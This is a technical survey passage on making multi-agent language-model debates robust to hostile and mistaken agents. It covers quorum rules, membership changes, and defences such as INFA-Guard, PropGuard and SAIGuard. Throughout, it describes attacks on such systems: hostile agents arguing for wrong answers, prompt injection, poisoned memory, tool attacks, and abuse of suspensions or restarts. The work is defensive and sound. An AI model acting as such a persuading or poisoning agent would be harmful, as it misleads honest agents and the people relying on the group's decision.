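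Requiring four accusers can still fail as a safeguard if honest agents make the same mistake because they have read the same arguments. By round three, agents 4 to 7 all back C. If they treat disagreement as a sign of dishonesty, the four of them can expel agents 1, 2 and 3.

A high threshold also takes time to reach. Subraveti, Tanaraksiritavorn and Mishra (2004), in *Flexible Intrusion Tolerant Group Membership Protocol*, report that a third of a group takes much longer to suspect a compromised member than the first member does. They therefore introduced a suspended state. The current leader can suspend a member after only a few accusations, and the others then discard its messages. Removal requires accusations from more than a third of the group. If too few arrive in time, the leader reinstates the member and sends it the information it missed.

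In Subraveti and colleagues' simulated groups of four to twelve members, faulty members spent about 50 to 100 milliseconds suspended, during which earlier protocols would have treated them as normal. The simulations covered only the removal of faulty members, but a low threshold for suspension also helps attackers. If one accusation is enough, agents 6 and 7 could suspend all five honest agents, and even a one-round suspension would exclude them from a third of the debate. Allowing each agent only one open accusation at a time would limit agents 6 and 7 to suspending two honest agents at once.

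### Letting agents test each other

Well before the Byzantine generals problem was posed, hardware engineers studied groups whose members judge each other. In *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, a 1966 report that preceded a 1967 journal paper, Preparata, Metze and Chien considered units of a computer that test one another. Each test gives a pass or a fail. A good unit's verdict is always right, while a faulty unit's can be anything. The engineers asked when the verdicts are enough to identify every faulty unit if there are at most t.

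Identifying the faulty units from their tests of one another provably requires n ≥ 2t + 1, where n is the number of units and t is the most that may be faulty. Suppose up to three of six units may be faulty, and the units form two camps of three. If every unit passes its own camp and fails the other, either camp could be the faulty one.

With seven units and a limit of three faulty ones, at least four are good, and the good units all pass each other. The engineers therefore look for a ring of at least four units in which each unit passes the next. If any unit in the ring is good, the unit it passes must be good too, and so on around the ring, so the units are either all good or all faulty. There are too many of them to all be faulty, so they are good, and their verdicts on the remaining units can be trusted.

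Seven units can thus identify up to three faulty ones, although seven members can guarantee Byzantine agreement only if at most two are faulty. The limits differ partly because the identification method assumes a single, reliable record of all verdicts, which the program running a debate could provide.

Each unit needs at least t testers, since otherwise all its testers might be faulty. Seven units in a circle can meet this requirement if each tests the next three, which takes 21 tests instead of the 42 needed for everyone to test everyone. Preparata and colleagues also describe a repeated process that finds at least one faulty unit, replaces it and tests again, which needs only n + 2t − 2 tests per pass, or 11 here.

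If agents in the debate pass anyone who gives the same answer as they do and fail everyone else, the diagnosis amounts to a majority vote. In round one, agents 1 to 4 form a ring of four, so the method clears them and rejects agents 5, 6 and 7. This leaves only agents with the right answer, but it also rejects agent 5, which made an honest mistake. In round three, agents 4 to 7 form the ring, so the method rejects agents 1, 2 and 3. The theorem doesn't apply in that round because four agents now back the wrong answer, but no one could tell this from the test results.

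Agents could instead judge the quality of each other's arguments, but the theorem requires every verdict from an honest agent to be right. If all seven agents test each other, the five honest ones give 20 verdicts on honest agents and 10 on hostile ones. With the error rates used above, all 30 verdicts are right in only about 4% of debates.

Each unit must also remain either good or faulty throughout the tests. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* describes honest but mistaken agents as "*temporary* Byzantine agents", because discussion may correct them. Persuasion can also lead a correct agent into error, so a verdict from round one may be out of date by round two.

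Replay comes much closer to what the theorem requires, because an honest tester's verdict is always right if outputs are exactly repeatable. But it still clears agents whose declared program reaches the wrong answer.

### Everyone has to switch at the same point

After the group decides to remove an agent, its members need to switch to the new list at the same point. Suppose the group wrongly removes agent 5 and lowers the quorum from five of seven to four of six, but agents 1, 2 and 5 have not yet heard. The hostile agents, 6 and 7, can join those three in voting for C, which makes five votes under the old list, and join agents 3 and 4 in voting for B, which makes four under the new one. Both decisions look valid, and only the hostile agents voted for both. Keeping the quorum at five would prevent this, because any two groups of five among the original seven share at least three agents,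 and only two agents are hostile.

Alvisi and colleagues describe the same danger in a data store with nine servers. Clients read from any six, which is enough to tolerate one faulty server. To tolerate two, they must read from seven. If one client announces this change to seven servers, a client that still reads from six may reach only four of those seven. Two of the four may be faulty, which would leave the correct ones without a majority. The client must therefore announce the change to enough servers to overlap sufficiently with any quorum another client might still be using. Switching safely between tolerating one faulty server and tolerating two takes 11 servers, while always tolerating two takes nine.

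Rampart coordinates the change with numbered membership lists, called views. Each view adds or removes one member. The members switch as follows:

1. When a member receives a new view, it stops sending ordinary messages and sends the old group a marker that ends its contribution to the old view.
2. Once it has such a marker from every remaining member, it sends the others the old messages it has accepted, with the signatures that prove they are valid.
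3. Once it has received these collections from everyone in the new view, it processes any messages it had missed, adopts the view and resumes normal work.

If a member never sends its marker, the others request its removal too. Rampart blocks new members until the switch is complete, because a larger group might need more removal requests than the existing members have made.

An honest member that loses its connection may also be removed from the group and have to rejoin. Before its removal, it may have processed messages in a different order from the other members. Reiter gives the example of servers that let a client see one of two competing data sets but not both. A server that processes the two requests in the opposite order could grant access to the wrong one. Rampart can therefore hold back a member's outgoing messages until the order is certain. In a debate, the program could delay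 emails and other tool calls until it has settled who belongs to the group.

Reiter's *Secure group membership protocol* (1994) requires fewer than a third of the members of every view to be faulty. If the group wrongly removes agent 5, two of the remaining six are hostile. That is exactly a third, so the protocol's guarantee no longer holds, even if the agents switch to the new view in perfect coordination.

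Later protocols allow more flexible membership changes. Guerraoui, Komatovic and colleagues (2020) handle networks with no limit on message delay, where members cannot agree on exactly who belongs. A majority records the sequence of changes from a known starting group, and members exchange their state before each transition. In *Foundations of Dynamic BFT* (2022), Duan and Zhang formally define agreement among replicas that can join and leave, and report that their protocol handles such changes without slowing down. *Hydra* (2026) uses temporary configurations to process membership requests alongside ordinary ones.

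A debate run by one trusted program doesn't need any of this machinery, because the program can collect every answer from a round and settle the membership list before it writes the next prompts. It must use the same list for the prompts, the vote and the quorum.

### Removal, replacement and reduced weight

Operators can respond to a flag without shrinking the group. The table shows how each response changes slack, counting half a vote as half a member.

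| Response | Flag is right | Flag is wrong | Accuracy needed to raise expected slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent | +2 | −1 | More than 1 in 3 |
| Silence it but keep it on the list | +1 | −2 | More than 2 in 3 |
| Replace it with an honest agent | +3 | 0 | Any |
| Halve its vote | +1 | −½ | More than 1 in 3 |

The second row follows from a condition that Simões Silva and colleagues use for replicas that go offline for a clean restart. If up to k restart at once, the group needs n ≥ 3f + 2k + 1. An offline replica cannot vote but still counts towards the group's size, which sets the quorum. An operator who quarantines an agent for more than a moment should therefore take it off the voting list and recalculate the quorum.

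Replacement looks best in the table only because the table assumes that the new agent is honest. If the newcomer is Byzantine with probability r, the expected change in slack is 3(p − r), so replacement helps only if the flagged agent is more likely than the newcomer to be Byzantine. A fresh copy of the same model that reads the same poisoned web page is no improvement. Even an honest newcomer may be persuaded if it joins after round two and starts by reading the debate, so it should first answer alone. When agents belong to different owners, the operator may have no substitute, or may have to accept one from the owner it distrusts. INFA-Guard, a system for repairing a debate after an attack, includes a replacement step.

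Reducing an agent's vote is less drastic than removing the agent. With weighted votes, the total weight must be more than three times the hostile weight. Seven agents with one vote each, two of them hostile, meet this condition because 7 is more than 6. If the operator wrongly removes an honest agent, the total falls to 6 and the condition fails, but halving that agent's vote leaves a total of 6.5, which still meets it.

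A quorum of 4.5 works whether or not the flag was right. Any two quorums share a weight of at least 2.5, which is more than the hostile agents can have, and the honest agents together have at least the 4.5 needed for a quorum. The operator can therefore act on one doubtful flag without risking the guarantee. Halving the votes of two honest agents by mistake would use up the whole margin.

Halving a suspected agent's vote may not reduce its influence enough. In round three of the example, halving the votes of agents 6 and 7 leaves B and C tied at 3, while cutting them to a quarter lets B win by 3 to 2.5. Reducing an agent's vote also doesn't make its hostile arguments less persuasive, so the program should withhold its messages as well.

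Self-Anchored Consensus, the scoring method from *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, gives some evidence that temporary measures can work. Its filter starts afresh each round, and no agent is removed from the group. In a test on 30 maths problems, the group had four strong honest agents and three others, each either hostile or weak but honest. When every agent received messages from all the others, the majority of honest agents was right on 87% of problems with one hostile agent, 83% with two and 93% with three. The sample is small, and the hostile agents were the same easily recognised kind used in the method's other tests.

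When an agent is flagged for the first time and the fault is unproven, it is reasonable to withhold its messages and halve its vote. Full removal makes more sense once the fault is proven, or when the agent is likely to persuade other agents if it stays.

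## Repairing what the removed agent has already influenced

Removing agents 6 and 7 does not erase what the other agents have already read from them. In the seven-agent debate, agents 6 and 7 persuade agents 5 and 4, so four agents give the wrong answer although the attacker controls only two.

In theory, the classical bound n ≥ 3f + 1 covers honest agents that attackers win over, because f counts every member that may turn faulty during the run. A designer who expects two attackers to win over two honest agents should set f = 4, which requires at least 13 agents. But all 13 would read the same hostile arguments, so the attackers might win over more than two. If they can persuade every honest agent, no group is large enough. The operator therefore needs a way to restore the agents they have persuaded.

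### Treating the persuaded as well as the persuaders

*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines an infected agent as one outside the attacker's direct control whose answer passes a check in the opening round and fails it later. Agent 4 meets this definition in round three. Agent 5 meets it only if the check looks for the attacker's answer, C, rather than any wrong answer, because its first answer, D, was already wrong. Agent 5 still needs the same treatment, since it is now repeating the argument for C.

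Zhou and colleagues let attackers start spreading false content, then compared a defence that treated only the attackers with one that also treated the agents they had infected. When infected agents went untreated, the attack success rate after three rounds was 11% higher for poisoned memory and 30% higher for tool attacks.

INFA-Guard sorts agents into attackers, infected agents and benign ones. Its neural network resembles G-Safeguard's, but it also measures how much each agent's latest message differs from its previous one. An infected agent changes its position, while an attacker can hold the same one throughout. The network gives each agent separate probabilities of being an attacker and of being infected.

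INFA-Guard then checks these labels against the links between agents. An agent can pick up false content only from agents it hears from, so if an agent labelled "infected" has no suspicious neighbours, the label is probably wrong, or else one of its neighbours has escaped detection. This reasoning assumes that honest agents never reach a wrong answer on their own. The check is also of little use in a debate where every agent hears every other, because they all then have agents 6 and 7 as neighbours.

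INFA-Guard replaces each attacker with a copy of the benign agent that looks least like an attacker, copying that agent's model, role, memory and tools. It keeps each infected agent but has another language model rewrite the agent's latest reply to remove the false content. Zhou and colleagues expect infected agents to recover as they read better messages in later rounds.

They compared INFA-Guard with G-Safeguard, which cuts a suspect's outgoing links, and with a version of AgentXposed that questions agents about their intentions and expels suspects. These are the attack success rates after three rounds for GPT-4o-mini agents with randomly chosen links:

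| Attack | No defence | AgentXposed, expelling suspects | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected prompts, commonsense questions | 59.3% | 49.0% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| Injected prompts, general knowledge | 41.0% | 40.7% | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| Injected prompts, maths | 18.0% | 35.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Poisoned memory | 38.3% | 25.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |
| Tool attack | 67.5% | 50.3% | 13.1% | 2.1% |

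Expulsion looks very harmful here, but AgentXposed also finds its suspects differently. On maths, a version that questioned agents without expelling anyone raised the rate to 26.7%, so the questioning seems to cause some of the harm.

INFA-Guard's rewriting step complicates the comparison with G-Safeguard. The step uses GPT-4o, prompted to "Give the correct answer", to correct weaker GPT-4o-mini agents, so some of the gain may come from a better model answering the question. That can't explain all of the gain, though. An inspector that used GPT-4o to correct every message came close to INFA-Guard on commonsense questions with GPT-4o-mini agents (26.9%), but with Qwen3-235B agents it left the rate at 76.3%, against 13.4% for INFA-Guard.

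INFA-Guard's repair adds only 7% to the input tokens and 9% to the output tokens that the agents use themselves, compared with 65% and 207% for the version of AgentXposed that expels agents. But INFA-Guard needs labelled examples of attackers and infected agents for training. A less visible drawback is that replacing agents reduces the number of independent answers. If agents 6 and 7 become copies of agent 1, the group still has seven votes but only five independent first answers, and a mistake by agent 1 counts three times.

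### Tracing false content to its source

INFA-Guard corrects infected agents where it finds them. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PropGuard*, instead look for the messages that started the trouble, repair those and run the later part of the discussion again. PropGuard works in five steps:

1. It draws a graph with one point for each agent in each round. Links connect an agent to its own next round and to everyone who used its message.
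2. A small neural network scores each point from the agent's reply alone, and the three most suspicious become starting points.
3. An inspector, a small language model trained for the task, explores the graph from each starting point. It reads messages, memory and tool outputs, and at each step either adds a neighbouring point or stops.
4. Another model judges which of the collected points are harmful and whether the cause was a message, a tool, a memory entry or the agent itself. Harmful points with no harmful predecessor count as sources.
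5. PropGuard repairs the sources, for example by cleaning a poisoned memory, and then regenerates everything downstream of them in order.

In one PropGuard example, three of eight agents had instructions to argue for D on a question about logical fallacies, where the correct answer was A. The first answers favoured A by five to three. One round later the vote was seven to one for D, and the only vote for A came from an attacker pretending to waver. Then all eight backed D. Expelling the three attackers at that point would have left five honest agents all backing the wrong answer. PropGuard found the attackers' three opening messages, regenerated them and reran the debate, and all eight agents chose A.

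The second example, a poisoned-memory attack, shows why reading the content matters. The question was whether light fixtures are a fixed asset, and three agents had false reference passages saying they are not. By the last round, the scoring network gave its two highest scores to honest agents that still had the right answer. The inspector started from three honest agents but traced the messages back to the three attackers. It also wrongly named one honest agent as a source, but this did little damage because PropGuard only had that agent answer again, and the group recovered the correct answer.

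In both examples, a plain vote over the agents' first answers would have chosen the correct answer by five to three, so the repair recovered an answer the group had before the debate.

Yan and colleagues also tested PropGuard with the repair step swapped for pruning, which makes a cleaner comparison than AgentXposed because the detection stays the same. The table shows how often the majority of agents gave the right answer or, for tool attacks, resisted the attack:

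| Attack | No defence | Detection with pruning | Detection with repair and rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected prompts, commonsense questions | 55.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Tool attack | 51.7% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Poisoned memory | 53.3% | 85.0% | 93.3% |

Repair has a consistent advantage, but the evidence comes from few cases. All these figures are multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests 60 cases per attack and gaps of four, six and five cases. INFA-Guard did much worse here than in its developers' tests, although Yan and colleagues followed its experimental set-up and the agents again ran on GPT-4o-mini. Its attack success rate on tool attacks was 17.7%, compared with 2.1% in the developers' tests. PropGuard's rate was 7.3%.

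Training the inspector took about ten hours on eight H100 processors and required simulated attacks in which the true path of the false content was known. The rerun can also take a lot of computation. In the logical-fallacies example, PropGuard repaired three messages, but every message in the next two rounds was downstream of them, so it had to regenerate 19 of the 24 messages. Tracing saves a lot of work when an attack enters near the end of a chain, because few agents are affected, but it saves little in a fully connected debate, where everything after the first exchange is downstream.

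### Stopping a message before anyone reads it

Blocking a false message before it arrives makes repair unnecessary. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how each message would affect the group before delivering it. It adds the message's embedding to the recipient's and passes the result through a small neural network that mimics how information spreads along the links, so it does not need to run the language models. A second network, trained only on attack-free discussions, then tries to reconstruct the resulting state of each agent and of the whole group. It reconstructs familiar states well, so a large error suggests that the message would push the group into an unusual state.

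SAIGuard sets its alarm threshold at the median error in attack-free runs plus three times a robust estimate of the spread of those errors. It blocks suspicious messages from outside. If someone tampered with a message between two honest agents, it discards the message and asks the sender for a new one.

Across four kinds of attack and four network structures, the average attack success rate was 34.6% without a defence, 16.5% with XG-Guard (the best of the methods that act after an agent has spoken) and 5.4% with SAIGuard. Most of SAIGuard's advantage over XG-Guard came from poisoned-memory attacks, which succeeded 3.4% of the time with SAIGuard and 39.0% with XG-Guard. For injected prompts, the rates were close, at 8.5% with SAIGuard and 9.1% with XG-Guard.

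Asking for a new message works only if the sender is honest. If agent 6 has hostile instructions, it will write another argument for C. SAIGuard can replace malicious instructions with harmless ones, but only if the operator controls the agent's prompt. The simulation also predicts a change in embeddings, which is not the same as predicting whether agent 5 will find an argument convincing. A plausible case for C might pass as ordinary discussion, so the operator still needs a way to undo its influence.

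### Checkpoints and the domino effect

Distributed systems recover from errors by returning to a checkpoint, a saved copy of an earlier state. When there are several machines, their saved copies must be consistent with each other. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) illustrates the problem with two processes that pass a single token back and forth. If the system records the sender just before it sends the token and the connection just afterward, the combined record contains two tokens, which could never have occurred.

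The Chandy-Lamport algorithm uses markers to take a consistent snapshot of a system without stopping it. A process records its own state, then sends a marker on each outgoing connection before any further messages. A process that receives its first marker records its state immediately. It then records as in transit any messages that arrive on another connection before that connection's marker. The method assumes that messages on each connection arrive intact and in order, and that every process follows the rules, so a hostile agent could falsify its own part of the record.

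A consistent checkpoint is much easier to take when the debate runs in rounds. If one program collects all the answers before it delivers any, no messages are in transit between rounds, so saving every agent's context at that point is enough. Agents that talk at their own pace would need something like the markers.

Without coordinated checkpoints, one repair can force another. Suppose the operator restores agent 5 to a moment before it read agent 6's argument. Agent 4 has since read agent 5's argument for C, which the restored agent 5 never wrote. Agent 4 must then be restored too, and so must any agent that has read agent 4's arguments. If the saved copies are badly timed, this domino effect can push the whole group back to the start. Randell described this danger in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (1975) and proposed "conversations", in which a set of processes save their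 states together and can leave only after all of them have passed a test. A debate could similarly check every answer in a round before any agent moves on.

*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, divides recovery methods into those that use only checkpoints and those that also use logs. With a log, a crashed process can reload its checkpoint and process the same messages again to return to its state before the crash. But if hostile messages persuaded agent 5, replaying them with the same random choices would persuade it again. The operator has to remove those messages from the log. The agents then have to write their later replies again, because the logged replies no longer match what they would have written without the hostile messages.

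### Restarting agents on a schedule

All of this depends on someone noticing the attack. Castro and Liskov, who designed PBFT, wanted a repair that worked without detection, because a replica under an attacker's control may behave correctly until the attacker uses it to do harm. In *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* (2000), they restart every replica on a timer, whether or not anyone suspects it. The replica saves its data, reboots from a write-protected copy of its software and changes its cryptographic keys so that the attacker can no longer impersonate it. It then compares its data with the other replicas' and fetches any parts that are corrupt or out of date. The replica keeps taking part during recovery because it may well be healthy, and taking it offline could push the number of faults past what the system can tolerate.

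Scheduled restarts change what f means. In the original protocol, at most f replicas could fail over the system's lifetime. With recovery, any number can fail eventually, as long as no more than f do so within one window of vulnerability, roughly the time it takes to restart everyone. With four replicas, recovering one took at most 43 seconds for a small file system and 144 seconds for a larger one, which allowed windows of about 4 and 10.5 minutes. (Castro and Liskov simulated the reboot with a 30-second pause.)

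In the seven-agent debate, one exchange of messages is enough to exceed the limit of two wrong agents. After round two, agents 5, 6 and 7 all wrongly back C. Castro and Liskov also restart no more than f replicas at a time, which here means two, so seven agents would need four batches. At one batch per round, the debate would end before the last batch.

Deciding what a restarted agent should load is harder. A PBFT replica can check its data against the identical copies held by the good replicas. Agent 5's reasoning has no other copy, and the closest substitute is the transcript, which contains the arguments that persuaded it. Restarting from a write-protected copy is probably the useful part of the idea. An agent that restarts from its original instructions and the bare question, and answers before it reads anything else, gives the group an opinion that the debate has not influenced.

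### Four repairs for the seven-agent debate

Suppose the program flags agents 6 and 7 after round two, before anyone reads the round-two answers, and stops counting their votes. Agents 1 to 4 back B, and agent 5 has just switched to C. The debate has used 14 model calls, and one with no removals would use 21.

| Response | Further model calls | Arguments for C still in the prompts | What the group loses |
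|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the two agents' links | 5 | Their round-one arguments and agent 5's new one | Nothing from the honest agents |
| Also delete their earlier messages | 5 | Agent 5's argument, and mentions of C in other replies | The claims that honest rebuttals were answering |
| Return to the end of round one without them | 10 | None | Everything the honest agents worked out in round two |
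| Restart all five from the question | 15 | None | Their first answers as well |

If the program only cuts the links, B probably wins because the flagged agents' votes no longer count. But each honest agent has already read two hostile arguments and is about to read a third from an agent it has no reason to distrust.

Deleting the earlier messages from agents 6 and 7 also removes the signs that agent 5 was repeating their argument. To agent 4, the argument then looks like the independent opinion of an honest agent.

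Searching for the attackers' wording won't find their remaining influence, because infected agents put the claim in their own words. In the light-fixtures example, one honest agent called an attacker's point about removability "compelling". Even honest rebuttals repeat the claim they reject. Sometimes only the conclusion remains. In the logical-fallacies example, honest agents justified switching by saying that the consensus pointed to D, although five of the eight first answers had been for A. Programs that summarise earlier rounds to save space make this worse, since a summary can mix an attacker's claim with honest ones and omit who made each.

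Returning to the end of round one avoids all this, because the honest agents wrote their first answers before reading anyone else's. Agent 5 then reads four arguments for B and none for C. This takes five more calls and discards any real progress the agents made in round two, but it seems the best of the four options when the first answers are clean. If the operator can't make these calls, it can count the first answers without agents 6 and 7, which requires no new calls. B then wins four to one.

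A complete restart makes sense only if the trouble began before the debate, for example because all the agents had read the same poisoned web page. The operator has to remove the page first, or the new debate will have the same problem. Restarts also need a limit, because an attacker that can trigger one whenever the discussion goes against it could keep the group from ever deciding, or keep restarting the debate until the first answers happen to suit it.

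None of the four repairs works fully if the program has found agent 6 but not agent 7. Even after the complete restart, agent 7 is still in the debate and still argues for C.

### Actions that no rollback reaches

Shi and colleagues point out that once an agent has leaked data through a tool, later detection cannot bring the data back. Detection cannot undo emails, payments or public posts either. An infected agent can cause this damage as easily as an attacker, because it has its own tools and may itself treat C as true.

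A system can restore its own earlier state but cannot take back what it has sent to the outside world. Engineers call this the output commit problem. The solution is to hold each output until the system can no longer need to roll back to a point before it. In a debate, the program can queue emails and payments until after the vote, while still letting agents read files and search the web. Even a search can leak information, because the query leaves the system.

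Rerunning part of a debate can also repeat its side effects. If agent 2 placed an order in round two and the program returns to round one, agent 2 may place the order again. PBFT avoids this by attaching a timestamp to each request, so a replica executes a repeated request only once. This works because the repeated request is identical, but a language model may word its second order differently, and the shop will treat it as new.

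Anything agents write to persistent memory needs similar care, because it can carry the attacker's claim into debates that agents 6 and 7 never joined. If every entry records which agent wrote it, in which round, and which messages that agent had read, the operator can find and delete the entries that came after the first hostile message. Without those records, the operator must either keep entries it cannot trust or discard honest work along with them.

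## Members that follow the rules and are wrong together

Suppose nobody attacks the seven-agent debate, but four of the agents share a misconception and answer C. They sign their messages, reply on time and never contradict themselves, and replaying the debate reveals no fault either. Their only error is the answer itself, and the operator doesn't know it is wrong, so the operator has no grounds to quarantine them.

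He and Yu define an epistemic fault as a wrong judgement by a member that follows every rule of the protocol. Their Epistemic Byzantine Fault Tolerance (EBFT) adds such faults to the arithmetic of classical Byzantine fault tolerance. It describes a group that votes on whether to accept a single proposal, such as a change to a company's servers. A debate fits this form if the agents vote on whether to accept the leading answer.

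### Two budgets for honest mistakes

EBFT keeps f as the limit on Byzantine members and adds two budgets for everyone else. The budget e is the largest number of rule-abiding members expected to endorse the same false proposal. The budget u is the largest number whose support will be missing when the proposal is true, because they reject it, abstain, run out of time or give an answer that the program cannot match with the others. The quorum q then has to meet three conditions, shown here for ten members with f = 1 and u = 2:

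| Condition | What it ensures | Permitted q | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| q > f + e | A false proposal cannot reach the quorum | At least 5 if e = 3, at least 9 if e = 7 | Holds with the probability for which e was calibrated |
| 2q − n > f | Two conflicting proposals cannot both reach it | At least 6 | Certain, if at most f members are Byzantine |
| q ≤ n − f − u | A true proposal can reach it | At most 7 | Holds with the probability for which u was calibrated |

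With e = 3, the quorum can be six or seven. A quorum of seven would still be safe if e were actually five, while one of six would still allow a decision if u were actually three. With e = 7, no quorum works, because a safe one needs nine votes and the group is assured of only seven.

The condition that prevents conflicting decisions comes from the earlier quorum-intersection argument. It does not include e because a mistaken member still votes only once. Tolerating honest mistakes therefore takes fewer members than tolerating lies. Treating the three mistaken members as Byzantine would require 3(f + e) + 1 = 13 members, whereas EBFT needs eight.

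In the seven-agent debate, with f = 2 and a quorum of five, u has to be zero. If even one honest agent answers D by mistake, the hostile agents can block a decision.

### Measuring the budgets

The guarantees against false decisions and deadlock are only as reliable as the estimates of e and u. If each estimate has a 5% chance of being exceeded, both guarantees hold with a probability of at least 90%.

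To estimate e, He and Yu propose giving the group proposals already known to be false and counting how many members endorse each one. Individual error rates and pairwise correlations are not enough, because two groups can match on both and still differ greatly in how often six members are wrong at once.

Ruling out rare failures also takes a lot of testing. If no more than e members err together in any of 300 test cases, the chance that more than e will err together could still be about 1% (at 95% confidence). Showing that this chance is below one in a million would take about three million cases without a failure. The estimates go out of date, so He and Yu suggest renewing them every 30 days and after any change of model.

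The greater difficulty is that an attacker may choose a question because most models get it wrong. An estimate averaged over ordinary questions does not cover that case. He and Yu have not measured either budget on real models, and the numerical example in their paper is invented.

### Why counting votes cannot establish truth

Without some limit on shared errors, no voting rule can guarantee a true result. He and Yu prove this by taking any set of votes that a rule accepts, such as five signed votes for C, and comparing the case where C is true with the case where C is false and all five members make the same mistake. The names, signatures and counts are identical in both cases, so the rule accepts C either way. Raising the quorum does not help, because the argument works for any number of votes.

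A related theorem shows why adding copies of the same model does little to prevent errors. If every copy shares a misconception that affects 3% of questions, and the copies can fill the quorum by themselves, the group will accept a false answer at least 3% of the time, no matter how many copies there are.

### How often models make the same mistake

Software engineers met this problem in N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program in the hope that their bugs will differ. According to He and Yu, a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed that separately written programs can fail together.

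Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% at random. This is partly because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but shared errors make a vote less reliable whatever their cause.

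Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same architecture. Using models from several companies doesn't reliably solve this, though. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors even after allowing for company and architecture. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

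Shared errors also weaken the scoring methods described earlier. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. In Self-Anchored Consensus or DecentLLMs, a common misconception could therefore get high scores from nearly every agent.

Language models also tend to be wrong together when they forecast events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong at once, but the paper puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.77, averaging three equally good models reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were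 uncorrelated.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about one question in seven, some model had the correct answer but the majority vote was wrong. With 15 models and four options, a few of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

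Choosing models for their differences helps a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write. They compressed answers to the same open-ended prompts separately and in pairs, because texts with a similar structure compress better together. They then removed the effect of the answers' length and choice of characters.

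Groups of five models that differed most on this measure gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of similar ability. When four of the five votes had to match, the extra disagreement mostly led to unanswered questions. Tieman and Markou did not test debates, where agents that start out different may soon agree.

### Validators with different models and roles

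In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) built a voting system around varied validators. When an agent proposes a change to cloud servers, databases or access permissions, two to seven other agents judge whether it is safe. These validators use different models and have different roles, such as security auditor or backup reviewer. They judge separately, so none can persuade another.

The system avoids panels whose members have often erred together, gives more weight to validators with a good record, and lets some specialists veto a change. A separate program carries out the change only after checking the signed votes.

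| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One agent checking its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full system | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The unsafe changes came from 120 test scenarios, each run five times, so 0.3% amounts to about two approvals in 600 trials. The copies did no better than a single agent, as the theorem about copies would suggest. However, He and Yu used a small, fast model for all the copies, while the full system could also use two frontier models. Some of the gap between 21.0% and 0.3% may therefore be due to better models rather than greater variety.

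Varied roles also seem to matter. Giving every validator a generic role raised unsafe approvals to 14.8%, and removing the vetoes raised them to 3.7%. In a simulation where the validators' errors were fully correlated, the system approved 8.4% of unsafe changes.

He and Yu used only 100 scenarios, generated from templates, to estimate how often validators err together. Just 30 of the scenarios were unsafe, which is very little data on the failures that matter most.

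### Adding a different model to a debate

An agent running on a different model can correct the others in a debate, but it can also mislead them. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in three-agent debates. Two agents ran on Llama 3.1 70B. The third was another Llama agent, an honest gpt-oss-120b agent, or a hostile gpt-oss-120b agent that argued for a wrong answer fixed in advance. The table covers 262 hard maths problems, each run three times. The two middle columns describe the honest agents' first revision, and the last column gives their accuracy after five rounds.

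| Third agent | Answers changed | Changes that ended in a wrong answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another Llama | 12.3% | 89.1% | 42% |
| Honest gpt-oss-120b | 42.2% | 35.2% | 71% |
| Hostile gpt-oss-120b | 44.2% | 90.0% | 22% |

Nilayam and colleagues understate the danger of a hostile newcomer by emphasising the share of changes that ended in a wrong answer, which barely rose. The hostile agent also made the honest agents change their answers far more often, so changes to a wrong answer rose from 11% of all their first revisions to 40%. By the paper's formula, adding an unknown agent is worthwhile unless it is more than about 98% likely to be hostile. Judged by final accuracy, the threshold is about 59%, because an honest newcomer raises accuracy by 29 points and a hostile one lowers it by 20.

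The benefit may also come more from gpt-oss-120b's skill than from its being a different model. If it is better at maths than Llama 3.1 70B, any stronger model might have helped as much. When GPT-4.1 agents replaced the Llama ones, an honest gpt-oss-120b reduced the share of changes that ended in a wrong answer only from 73.6% to 58.8%.

Nilayam and colleagues also tested groups that already contained a hostile Llama agent. For problems on which every honest agent started with the right answer, they measured how often at least one of them ended with a wrong one. Replacing one of the two honest Llama agents with gpt-oss-120b cut this rate from 30.8% to 6.1%. But gpt-oss-120b is then one of the two honest agents being measured, so part of the drop may be only because it is harder to mislead. With GPT-4.1 agents, the rate fell from 9.1% to 5.4%. Each group had just one hostile agent, and the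 other agents could check the answers to the problems.

### Removing the agent that is right

When most of the group shares an error, outlier detectors flag the agents that are right, and acting on those flags can make the result worse.

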